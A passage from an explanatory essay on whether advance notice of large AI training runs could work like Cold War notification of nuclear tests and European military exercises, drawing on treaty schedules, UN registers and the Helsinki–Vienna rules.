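# Advance Notice of Large AI Training Runs: What Nuclear Test and Military Exercise Notification Can and Cannot Teach

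## What advance notice means, and what is being compared

Advance notice, or notification, means telling another party before an activity begins what will happen, when, where and on what scale. Since the Cold War, governments have notified each other of nuclear explosions, missile launches and large military exercises so that these would not come as a surprise or be mistaken for something worse. Some people now propose that before a company trains a very large AI model, the company or its government should disclose the expected amount of computation, the dates and the location of the machines. The question is whether notifying rivals or regulators would do for AI what the older notices did for tests and exercises.

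Notice can go to a regulator or to a rival government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify their regulator, the US government, before a frontier training run, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how their internal AI capabilities are developing. The nuclear and military notices went from one government to a rival, so they are more like an arrangement between Washington and Beijing than a company's report to its own regulator. A regulator can compel a company in ways that no state can compel another.

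### Training runs, clusters and FLOP

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes those parameters. Computers feed a batch of data through the model, compare its output with the desired output, adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. At the end, the developer has a file of parameters that it can copy, use or train further.

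A large training run needs far more AI chips than one machine can hold, so it uses a cluster, a set of chips networked closely enough to work on the same run. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European Union law flags models at 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York laws use a threshold of 10^26. A cluster that sustained 10^19 operations a second would pass the European threshold in about twelve days and the American one in just under four months.

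Such a line is a threshold, the size above which someone must announce an activity or must not carry it out. "Large" has no other fixed meaning in this debate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a restriction on large training runs as equivalent to a restriction on runs above a compute threshold, but describes this as an imprecise way to reduce risk. Much of the danger may come later, when a developer trains a finished model further or runs it, and better algorithms will probably allow dangerous runs with less and less computation. A notice based on FLOP therefore gives the size of a training run, which may not correspond to the risk that worries the recipient.

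Advance notice is at least conceivable because developers plan large runs ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a state-of-the-art run often occupies tens of thousands of chips, so a company has strong reasons to estimate the computation beforehand, if only to allocate the chips and set the budget. It can base the estimate on the model's design and the amount of training data. Before the run starts, then, the company already has at least an estimate of the number that a notice would contain.

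### Notice, limits, licences, inspections and later reports

Advance notice leaves the sender free to go ahead. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that in 2013 a UN expert group listed the announcement of planned spacecraft launches among its confidence-building measures. Other states learn of the launch and may complain, but the launching state does not need anyone's consent.

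A limit forbids activity above a certain size, whether or not anyone announces it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that cap in proposing a treaty that would ban AI training above a set threshold.

Under a licence, the actor has to wait for permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which a developer may not train a model above a compute threshold until a public authority approves its application. The application must state how many floating-point operations the run will use, so it contains what a notice would, but the authority can also refuse the run.

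An inspection relies on what someone else observes instead of what the actor reports. Under the 2025 treaty proposal, inspectors would check that the code for a training run uses only approved techniques.

A report after the event is the easiest of these to mistake for advance notice, because officials call both "notification". In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). According to the White House's account of the summit that followed, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026), the two governments agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. Messages about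 an incident would come after it, and the account describes no obligation on either side to announce a training run.

In practice, governments combine these instruments. Puscas notes that states have often tied limits to notification requirements, and that a duty to announce an activity already contains some restraint because it discourages doing the same thing unannounced. She keeps the categories apart by counting a measure as a constraint only if its original wording calls for restraint. By that test, a rule requiring developers to announce any run above 10^26 FLOP is notice, even if some developer stops at 9 × 10^25 to avoid having to announce.

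### Predictability, trust and warning

People who favour notice expect different things from it, and a notice can deliver one of them without the others.

Predictability is the degree to which others can expect an activity before it happens. It does not require that they trust the actor. For example, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) report in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine. It did so through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which date from the Cold War. Relations were about as bad as they had been in decades, and American officials worried about nuclear escalation, but they could still point to the exchange as one thing that continued to work.

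Trust is a belief that the sender means no harm or will keep its word. Notices may build trust if many of them arrive and events keep matching them, but they can also reduce it. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention fill in regular declarations about their laboratories and research. Puscas reports that few do so consistently, and that some declarations contain errors because officials ran out of time or national agencies failed to coordinate. Such honest mistakes can feed the doubts that the declarations should remove. Announcing one run also gives no evidence that a second, secret run does not exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects a joint allied project open to monitoring to provide reassurance that there are no secret clusters or runs, but such a project is a much heavier arrangement than notice.

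The lead time is the interval between a notice and the start of the activity. A regulator could use it to ask questions or get its testers ready, but a long lead time makes the notice vaguer. *AI Model Registries* (2024) observes that a developer who registers a model early gives regulators plenty of time to analyse the information but cannot yet assess the model's capabilities. Early registration is required in other industries despite this drawback. American drug makers must register new drugs before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register before they manufacture.

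Warning carries more risk between rivals. *The Closing Window* argues that shared information would help states judge whether a rival is close to a catastrophically dangerous system, and so when to agree on mutual restraint. But a state with that information might equally decide to speed up. It would have received excellent warning, and neither side would be safer. Any claim that notice "worked", for nuclear tests or anything else, therefore has to specify which of the three the notice delivered and to whom.

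### How confidence-building measures entered the AI debate

Diplomats classify advance notice as a confidence-building measure. In the narrow sense, such a measure makes a state's activities easier for others to understand without limiting its forces or weapons. UN usage is somewhat wider. Puscas quotes a standard definition that begins with "planned procedures to prevent hostilities" and ends with mutual trust between countries, and her typology also allows for constraints. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary measures, including notification of major military activities.

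An early attempt to carry the idea over to the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT came from a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted. The proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in August 2023, five months after GPT-4, and now belong to the history of the debate. Participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society settled on a list:

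- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- system cards, which document a model's intended uses, limitations and test results
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

The list does not include notice of training runs, and two remarks elsewhere in the proceedings suggest why. Shoker and colleagues write that nobody can be sure what a model can do even after training, and that further testing often reveals new capabilities, which makes the finished model the natural thing to exchange information about. They also separate safety research from performance research, and explain that commercial labs are often willing to publish their safety research because it reveals little of their performance research. The scale and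 timing of a training run belong in the performance category. The participants may never have considered notice, but it would have fitted badly with a list when much of its appeal was that it left competitive secrets alone.

The UNIDIR report describes a May 2024 workshop where officials from a range of countries scored ten suggested measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and a new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI scored lowest, at 2.5. On legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, paying to train other countries' reviewers scored 3.3, and publishing general information about one's own reviews scored 3.0. Puscas cautions that the scores illustrate one consultation and do not represent all states. The gaps are also too small to support firm conclusions,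 though officials unsurprisingly tended to give higher scores to measures that reveal and commit to little. Notice of training runs was not on this list either, so the officials did not score it.

By late 2026 the United States and China had taken steps on hotlines and incident sharing, the first two items of the 2023 list. Lonergan reads their new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement. Advance notice would be another voluntary measure of this kind. The AI literature on confidence-building contains no ready-made case for it, so its supporters have to argue from the nuclear and military record.

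### The argument by analogy

Set out in full, that argument runs as follows.

1. Advance notice of nuclear tests and large military exercises reduced surprise and misreading.
2. It did so because the activity left a signature, the threshold could be measured, plans were firm enough to announce, a channel existed for the message, and the disclosure was tolerable to the sender.
3. Large AI training runs meet the same conditions.
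4. So advance notice of large training runs would reduce surprise and misreading too.

A signature is a physical trace that outsiders can detect without the actor's help. For example, an underground explosion shakes the ground, and other countries' seismometers pick it up. States call their seismometers, satellites and other remote sensors national technical means. When an activity has a signature, anyone who gives a false notice, or none, runs some risk of being caught. Shoker and colleagues write that, with military AI, lying is easier when a technology offers little evidence of what its owner plans.

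The threshold condition requires agreement on which events need a notice. For nuclear tests, the relevant quantity was yield, the energy an explosion releases, stated in kilotons of TNT. For AI, it would have to be FLOP, although FLOP measures the computation that goes into a model rather than an output such as yield.

Whether there are firm plans to announce in advance depends on the activity. An army can announce an autumn manoeuvre months ahead, but it cannot do the same for a snap exercise, because commanders order those without warning the troops taking part.

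The older notices passed between governments that ran the tests and commanded the troops themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats an observation by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. A communication channel is also of little use if one side ignores it. Shoker and colleagues recount that the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US Defense Secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States.

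Disclosure is tolerable when the sender loses less by giving notice than it expects to gain. According to the 2023 proceedings, states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. Companies with competitors have their own reasons to stay silent.

The next two sections use the records of nuclear tests and European exercises to test premise 1. The sections after those test premises 2 and 3, condition by condition. Premise 2 is the easiest to take for granted. Notices may have coincided with calmer relations without causing them, in which case a training run could meet all five conditions and the notice could still achieve nothing. The conditions also may not matter equally to every recipient. A rival government that cannot detect an unannounced run has to rely on the sender's word, while a domestic regulator that can legally demand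 a company's records does not need the run to have a detectable signature.

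## How nuclear tests were announced in advance

The United States and the Soviet Union had no treaty duty to tell each other in advance about their underground weapon tests until 1990, when a new protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty created one. The protocol's notification schedule starts with a yearly forecast and ends with the exact time of the explosion, which makes it the closest nuclear precedent for announcing a training run. But it has been used very little. The last Soviet test took place before the protocol came into force, and Soviet and Russian inspectors monitored only two American tests.

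### The treaty of 1974

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. Edward Ifft, one of the negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that they produced the whole text in five weeks. The treaty's 150-kiloton cap is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It was a real constraint, because between 1972 and 1976, when the cap took effect, the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 larger tests and the United States at least 13.

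Under the original arrangements for checking the cap, each side would give the other the true yields and locations of some past explosions in each geologically distinct part of its test sites, with details such as the depth of the water table and the porosity of the rock. Seismologists needed these figures because the same explosion shakes the ground more strongly in some rocks than in others. The exchange was to happen only when both countries ratified the treaty, and for years they did not. In 1976 each agreed to observe the limit anyway, although, as Ifft points out, they lacked the data that everyone considered essential for monitoring it.

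According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a series of violations, beginning with a test on 10 August 1978 that had an apparent yield above 200 kilotons. American and British seismologists disagreed about how to calculate Soviet yields, and specialists eventually accepted the lower British estimates. The negotiators had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would be a matter for consultation and would not count as violations. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

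This quarrel was about the size of the explosions. American instruments had picked them up, so Washington already knew that the tests had happened. Six months' notice of a test's date would not have settled whether its yield was 140 kilotons or 200, which required better measurements. The Reagan administration rejected the treaty over its verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and in 1987 began to negotiate new protocols. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed them on 1 June 1990. The protocols introduced advance notice as one part of a system for measuring yields.

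### The schedule in the 1990 protocol

Section IV of the protocol sets out who must send what, and when.

| When | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 June of the preceding year | Testing side | Number of tests planned above 35 kilotons and above 50 kilotons |
| At least 200 days before the test | Testing side | Planned date, coordinates to the nearest minute, depth, rock type, yield band |
| Within 20 days of receiving that notice | Other side | Its choice of verification method |
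| At least 120 days before the test | Testing side | Geological data |
| 48 hours before the test | Testing side | Exact time |
| Immediately, whenever plans change | Testing side | The change |

The June declaration contains only numbers. It arrives seven months before the year it covers begins and nineteen months before that year ends, so the other government can estimate how many inspectors and how much equipment it will need, though it does not yet need to know where to send them.

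The 200-day notice is the first to describe a particular explosion. It gives coordinates to the nearest minute, and a minute of latitude is a little under two kilometres, so they identify a small part of a very large test site. The yield is much less precise. The notice places the planned explosion above 35 or above 50 kilotons, and the treaty forbids anything over 150, so a test in the upper band could be anywhere from 50 to 150 kilotons. Nothing on the list describes the weapon itself, so the testing side discloses much more about the site than about the device.

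Next the other side has to say which checks it will carry out. For a test above 35 kilotons, it may send inspectors to the site. Above 50 kilotons, it may also measure the yield with a cable in a second hole near the weapon and record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the testing country. Ifft places the American stations in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state. The testing side needs the answer early because the choice affects its own work, which may include drilling the second hole.

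The geological data, provided 120 days before the test, help the visitors interpret what their instruments will record. They receive the exact time two days before the explosion, so they can have those instruments running. The duty to report changes keeps the earlier notices usable, since weather and many other things can delay a test.

Almost every detail of this schedule makes sense as preparation for an inspection. The thresholds for notice are the same as those for verification. The recipient also has its own deadline, which would be pointless if the notice were only meant to inform. Ifft remembers the protocol as requiring notice of all test explosions, but the dated steps in Section IV apply only to tests of 35 kilotons or more. Drafters who mainly wanted to avoid surprise would have had little reason to set that minimum, since a 20-kiloton explosion can be as unexpected as a 60-kiloton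 one.

The preparations took up much of the 200 days. A history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that handled these visits, describes the preparations in a chapter that the Federation of American Scientists has put online. In February and March 1991, Soviet and American experts met in Washington to plan how a Soviet team would travel to Nevada, install its equipment and monitor an explosion. The two sides had to identify every item of equipment, including tons of cable and metal tubing, ship it from the Soviet Union, inspect it, and ship it again to the test site. A second meeting, held in June to plan the same steps for another test, was just as long and detailed.

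### Two monitored tests

The treaty and its protocol entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the verification rights began 200 days later, on 29 June 1991. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the last Soviet test to 24 October 1990, seven weeks before entry into force, and the last American one to 23 September 1992. The full system therefore had less than fifteen months to operate, and only the United States tested during that time.

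Within days of the treaty taking effect, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many tests above 35 kilotons they planned for 1991. The United States declared two, and the Soviet Union replied that it would use its right to monitor them.

The first monitored test was Hoya, in September 1991. The experts were holding their first meeting in Washington in late February, 200 days before the test. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas* reported that the weapon lay 2,200 feet underground, that the Department of Energy put its yield between 20 and 150 kilotons, and that instruments in Las Vegas, 105 miles away, detected the motion. It also reported that weather delayed the explosion several times. The protocol requires the testing side to pass on such changes immediately.

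Accounts differ on whether the Soviet team was present for the test itself. The newspaper reported that Soviet scientists had spent several weeks monitoring the preparations but were absent on the day. Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, writes that a Soviet team "observed" the test, though he may be referring to the whole visit. Either way, the notice had given the team time to travel to the site and work there for several weeks.

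The second was Junction. Willford dates it to 6 March 1992, but *Operation JULIN*, an account of the last American test series, gives 26 March and calls it a treaty verification test. If the later date is right, the 200-day notice was due by 8 September 1991, when the Soviet Union still existed. The inspectors who came were Russian, so the procedure had outlasted one of the two states that negotiated it, which is a small point in favour of detailed written routines.

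The United States must have given notice of at least the two tests that were monitored, and it may have given notice of others. *Operation JULIN* lists another test, Lubbock, in October 1991, with the same public yield range of 20 to 150 kilotons. That range straddles the 35-kiloton threshold, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether Lubbock required notice, though Moscow would have known.

In 1991 the Soviet Union announced nuclear tests but conducted none. Gorbachev had begun the year with a limited moratorium, but in June he announced two tests for later in the year at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States promptly declared that it would send inspectors. In August, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup. On August 29, Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, closed the site, according to another document on the website of the Federation of American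 Scientists. A nuclear device that the Soviets had placed there that year for a planned test was left behind. Gorbachev then declared a new moratorium, and American inspectors never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty.

So the American government expected two explosions, and neither took place. That kind of error does no harm. An explosion without notice would have challenged the system much more. No such explosion above 35 kilotons is known, though with so few tests this means little. The Arms Control Association (2025) counts more than 2,056 nuclear test explosions by eight countries. Soviet and Russian teams monitored two of them under this schedule, or about one in a thousand.

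The notices gave inspectors enough time to prepare, which was their purpose. It is much harder to credit them with calming relations. By 1991 the two countries were already destroying missiles in front of each other's inspectors under a different treaty, and the Cold War was ending for reasons unrelated to test schedules. Ifft reports greater confidence after a joint experiment in 1988, in which each side measured one explosion at the other's test site, and participants still spoke warmly of it at a reunion ten years later. But they had spent weeks working beside their former enemies and had obtained a measurement, neither of which a notice of a test date provides.

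The episode provides some evidence that advance notice made testing more predictable. For about a year, each government knew which large explosions the other was planning and could plan its own work around them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the treaty as the first agreement between the two countries to share data about their nuclear testing programmes, after four decades of testing. The treaty would be a stronger precedent for AI if it had ever operated when relations between the two countries were poor.

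### Explosions for peaceful purposes

A companion treaty of 1976 dealt with nuclear explosions outside the weapon test sites. The Soviet Union used nuclear devices to put out oil well fires, to excavate and to explore the deep structure of the earth. Ifft reports 124 such explosions by the Soviet Union and 27 by the United States. They complicated any limit on weapon tests, because a country can also learn something about bombs from an explosion that digs a canal, and no instrument can detect the country's intent.

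The negotiators classified explosions by location to avoid having to judge intent. Each country declared its weapon test sites. Any nuclear explosion inside them counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and fell under the second treaty. The text, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library publishes, sets the same limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion. It allows a group of explosions to reach 1.5 megatons in total if the other side can identify each one and determine its yield.

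The 1990 protocol to this treaty requires at least 180 days' notice before the crew begins to put the explosive in place, for every explosion regardless of yield. On paper, this is broader than the rule for weapon tests. That makes some sense because a peaceful explosion could happen anywhere in a very large country, so the other side would have no fixed site to watch. In practice, both countries had lost interest in high-yield peaceful explosions, and Ifft writes that the treaty was never really used. The two rivals were willing to accept notice without a size threshold for an activity that both were giving up, but they might not have accepted it for a programme they cared about.

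### Reports within a week of the explosion

The UN General Assembly tried something less demanding in 1986. Resolution 41/59 N, *Notification of Nuclear Tests*, called on every state that tested to send the Secretary-General the date and time, exact location and depth, site geology, and estimated yield within one week of each explosion. The Secretary-General would pass this data to all states immediately and publish a register each year.

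These reports would come after the test, so they could not have prevented a surprise. The resolution's stated aim was to improve independent monitoring and so make it easier to verify a future ban on all tests. In one respect it asked for more than the American–Soviet protocol, since the testing state would give the whole world an actual estimate of the yield. But it was only a request, with no provision for inspections or penalties.

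A year later the Assembly widened the request in resolution 42/38 C, asking states that did not test to submit any data they had on other countries' explosions. Australia and New Zealand did so. In the United Nations' *Notification of nuclear tests* (1989), Australia listed twelve presumed explosions in the last three months of 1988: six Soviet, four French and two American. Australia worked out their times, places and approximate yields from seismic records.

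The figures from Australia and New Zealand show what the testing states could have added. Both countries reported a French explosion at Fangataufa Atoll at the end of November 1988 (1 December in New Zealand). Australia estimated its yield at 20 to 80 kilotons and New Zealand at 100. Australia warned that its yield estimates were not accurate enough to judge treaty compliance. The resolution had asked testing states to supply the depth of their tests, but New Zealand noted that France did not provide authoritative depths. New Zealand relied instead on a French minister, who had spoken of 500 to 700 metres under the lagoon, and on the Cousteau Foundation, which suggested 800 to 1,000.

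Later notes follow the same pattern. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) transmits information from Australia, as do the 1995 and 1997 notes. The United Nations' *General and Complete Disarmament* (1996) lists two Chinese and five French tests that Australia detected in 1995. Australia sent that list in May 1996, almost a year after the first test on it. A testing state may have reported in some other year, but the information in these notes comes from other countries' seismometers.

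This is the weakest of the nuclear precedents and perhaps the most instructive for a voluntary scheme. The request was modest, the activity was already detectable, and the list of data was short. Even so, the register for 1995 had to rely on Australia, which had no tests of its own to report and could supply data only because seismic waves from the explosions reached it.

### Chemical explosions under a complete ban

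Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits parties from carrying out any nuclear explosion, so they have no lawful tests to announce. The 1974 treaty banned only tests above 150 kilotons. Because the threshold for notice was 35 kilotons, parties could still announce lawful tests between the two limits. Similarly, if a treaty banned AI training runs above some amount of computation, developers could announce only the runs below that limit.

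The 1996 treaty has a notice provision, but it concerns conventional explosives. Mines and quarries sometimes set off charges large enough for the treaty's monitoring stations to detect the tremor. The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) asks each party to report voluntarily, and beforehand if possible, any single chemical explosion that uses the equivalent of 300 tonnes of TNT or more. The report should include the place, the time, the amount and type of explosive, the layout of the charges and the purpose of the blast.

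If a station records a sudden shock in a mining region, an analyst with no other information must ask whether it was a small nuclear test. If the government has already reported, say, a 400-tonne quarry blast at that place and hour, the analyst can compare the signal with the report and, if they fit, move on. According to the treaty, the reports are meant to help resolve concerns that arise when someone misinterprets data from chemical explosions, and to help calibrate the stations.

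This notice comes closest of all the nuclear notices to a confidence-building measure in the narrow sense. It limits nothing and does not lead to an inspection, though a party may invite others to visit the site. It also covers far smaller events than the American–Soviet schedule, since 300 tonnes is less than a hundredth of 35 kilotons. The sender reveals little, because a quarry's timetable is rarely classified.

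The usefulness of reporting a quarry blast depends on the monitoring network, however. The report prevents a false alarm only where the network would otherwise have raised one, and analysts can believe it because they can compare it with a recorded signal. A false report of a quarry blast might hide a small nuclear test for a while, but it would also draw analysts' attention to the right place and time.

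The treaty is not yet in force. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine states that still need to ratify it: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not.

### Testing and accusations in 2025 and 2026

North Korea is the only country known to have carried out full nuclear test explosions in this century, most recently in 2017. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, written after Russia decided in 2023 to withdraw its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adds that China, Russia and the United States continue weapons research at their former test sites. Activity at those sites causes suspicion. In October 2023, for example, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov suggested that the United States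 might be preparing something in Nevada.

The dispute intensified on 30 October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the start of nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also said Russia and China were testing in secret.

*President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) defends the claim in its title with quotations from US government reports. The accusation against Russia concerns very small experiments in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, even if only briefly. The United States holds that a complete test ban forbids these experiments, however little energy they release. A 2022 State Department report asserted that some Russian activities since 1996 had not met this standard. But according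 to an earlier passage that Schneider quotes, the United States does not know how many such experiments, "if any", Russia conducted in 2019. Some of his evidence is therefore less certain than the title suggests.

According to one of the quoted passages, Russia may be releasing nuclear energy from an "explosive canister", which would raise concerns about its duty to notify under the 1974 treaty. The phrase matches the 1990 protocol's definition of an explosion, but the accusation assumes that the duty covers experiments far below 35 kilotons, where the 200-day schedule does not apply. Ifft's recollection that all tests required notice would support the American reading, while the dated steps of Section IV would not. The notification rule looked exact in 1990, but it is now disputed because the activity has shrunk below the sizes its drafters had in mind.

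That argument does not apply to China, because the 1974 treaty binds only the United States and Russia. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide its seismic signal. China rejected the charge. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Advance notice could hardly have helped in this case, because China either had no test to announce or was trying to hide one.

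The old schedule still applies to larger explosions. Ifft and Willford both write that the 1974 treaty and its protocol remained in effect after testing stopped, and the United States has treated them as binding in its complaints about Russia. If either country planned a test above 35 kilotons, it would have to give the other 200 days' notice and admit its inspectors on request. Looking back on the treaty, Ifft doubted that either side still had the equipment and trained people to carry out an inspection on short notice.

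## How military exercises in Europe were announced in advance

European states have announced large military exercises in advance since 1975, in both hostile and friendly periods. Their record is therefore a better guide to what advance notice can achieve between rivals than the nuclear schedule, which operated for little more than a year between two governments whose relations were already improving.

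An army on a large exercise moves tanks towards a border, brings in troops and builds up stocks of fuel and ammunition, much as it would before an invasion. A neighbour can therefore mistake one for the other. Sometimes the exercise is itself preparation for an invasion. Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, recall that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, used exercises as cover while it gathered forces around Czechoslovakia in 1968. Advance notice helps to prevent false alarms, but it is much less useful against deception because an invader can send a notice too.

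### The rules from 1975 to 2011

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* called on states to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". The commitment was voluntary, and it covered manoeuvres in the Soviet Union only within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left out most of its territory. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, writes that Moscow accepted the idea reluctantly, because stronger rules would have limited its freedom to put military pressure on its own allies.

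A second agreement, the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (U.S. Department of State, 1986), followed in September 1986. It lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the lead time to 42 days and covered all of Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. By 15 November each year, every state also had to send the others a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the following year. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in that calendar, and exercises above 75,000 had to be declared a year earlier still. The duty to announce therefore also limited the largest exercises, because a government that missed the deadline had to wait or make the exercise smaller.

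In 1990 the same group of states built these rules into the Vienna Document, which added a yearly exchange of data on their forces and a procedure for questioning unusual military activity. They lowered the threshold to 9,000 troops in 1992 and added thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery in 1994. The thresholds hardly changed after that. The current version took effect on 1 December 2011 and ended an 11-year deadlock, according to *Vienna Document 2011*, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's 57 members include Russia, the United States and Canada.

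| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice due for | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Lead time | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers due for | No fixed level; host decides | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
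| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year |

Lower figures apply to amphibious landings and parachute drops. All three agreements are political commitments, so a state that breaks one does not break a treaty.

### What a notice contains and how others check it

A Helsinki notice gave the name and purpose of the manoeuvre, the states involved, the type and number of troops, the area and the approximate dates. On the much longer Stockholm form, the sender lists each country's troops and tanks, the artillery, the helicopters and the expected number of aircraft sorties. The sender also gives the dates, area and tactical purpose of each phase of the exercise, such as transfer, active exercise and recovery.

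These details let other states check the notice against what they observe. If a state has announced that 14,000 soldiers will train in one district until 20 September, a satellite image of a large force in the next district, or of the same force still in place on 30 September, contradicts the notice. A notice that said only that "an exercise will take place in the autumn" would be consistent with almost anything other states observed.

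When an exercise exceeds the observation threshold, the host must invite up to two observers from every other state. It briefs them daily, gives them a map and takes them to see the main units and talk to commanders. The observers are meant to confirm that the exercise matches the notice and is "non-threatening in character". Judging whether it is non-threatening is harder. Blackwill and Legro report that in the autumn of 1988, when Moscow was describing its new military doctrine as defensive, Western observers saw almost no defensive operations in a Warsaw Pact exercise. The following June, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, visited the Soviet Union and described exercises there as "truly defensive". Soviet training may have changed in between. It may also be difficult to tell defence from attack by watching an exercise.

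Inspectors have more freedom than observers because their own government chooses where they go. Under the Stockholm rules, a state that doubts another's compliance can demand to inspect a specific area. The host must reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. They then have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, although the host can keep them out of sensitive sites. The host cannot delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

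The right to inspect matters most when no notice has arrived. A state that suspects an unannounced exercise can send inspectors, which gives the other side a reason to announce. But some governments have refused inspections. Lachowski records that Armenia turned away a Turkish team in 1993, during its war with Azerbaijan, and that Uzbekistan refused American inspectors twice in 2000, citing organisational problems and then a lack of money. The yearly limit creates another gap, because a government that has received three inspections does not have to accept another until the next January. In a 2010 article, the OSCE described a "usual run on inspections" each January that left none for the rest of the year.

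### Counting the notices

Blackwill and Legro count 69 exercises announced by NATO and 28 by the Warsaw Pact between 1975 and 1986, or about nine a year in total. NATO gave 36 of its notices, more than half, for exercises too small to require one, while the Warsaw Pact gave only four such notices.

The number of notifiable exercises jumped under the Stockholm rules. Lachowski counts 48 in 1987, 25 of them by the Warsaw Pact, and 39 in 1988. The lower threshold explains much of the increase, but there was also a political motive. American officials suspected the Pact of grouping unrelated activities together to make them large enough to announce.

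Blackwill and Legro report this suspicion without confirming it, but it is plausible because Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted credit for openness. But a Soviet division had only 11,500 to 12,500 soldiers, so it could train at full strength without any announcement. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of how much states revealed.

By 1990 the number of exercises announced each year had fallen to ten, and from 1991 to 2003 it never exceeded eight. In 2003 there was one. Lachowski attributes the fall to smaller armies and budgets, a reduced sense of threat, and the use of computer simulation in place of troops. Europe was safer, but its governments saw less of each other's training. Several governments proposed lowering the thresholds for notification, or requiring each state to announce at least its largest exercise of the year, but states could not agree on either proposal.

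### Notice and the thaw

These figures don't measure whether governments misread fewer exercises. Measuring that would require comparing similar exercises with and without notice, along with a record of how worried the other side was. The historical record allows only a rough version of this comparison, in which the rules and the political climate changed at different times.

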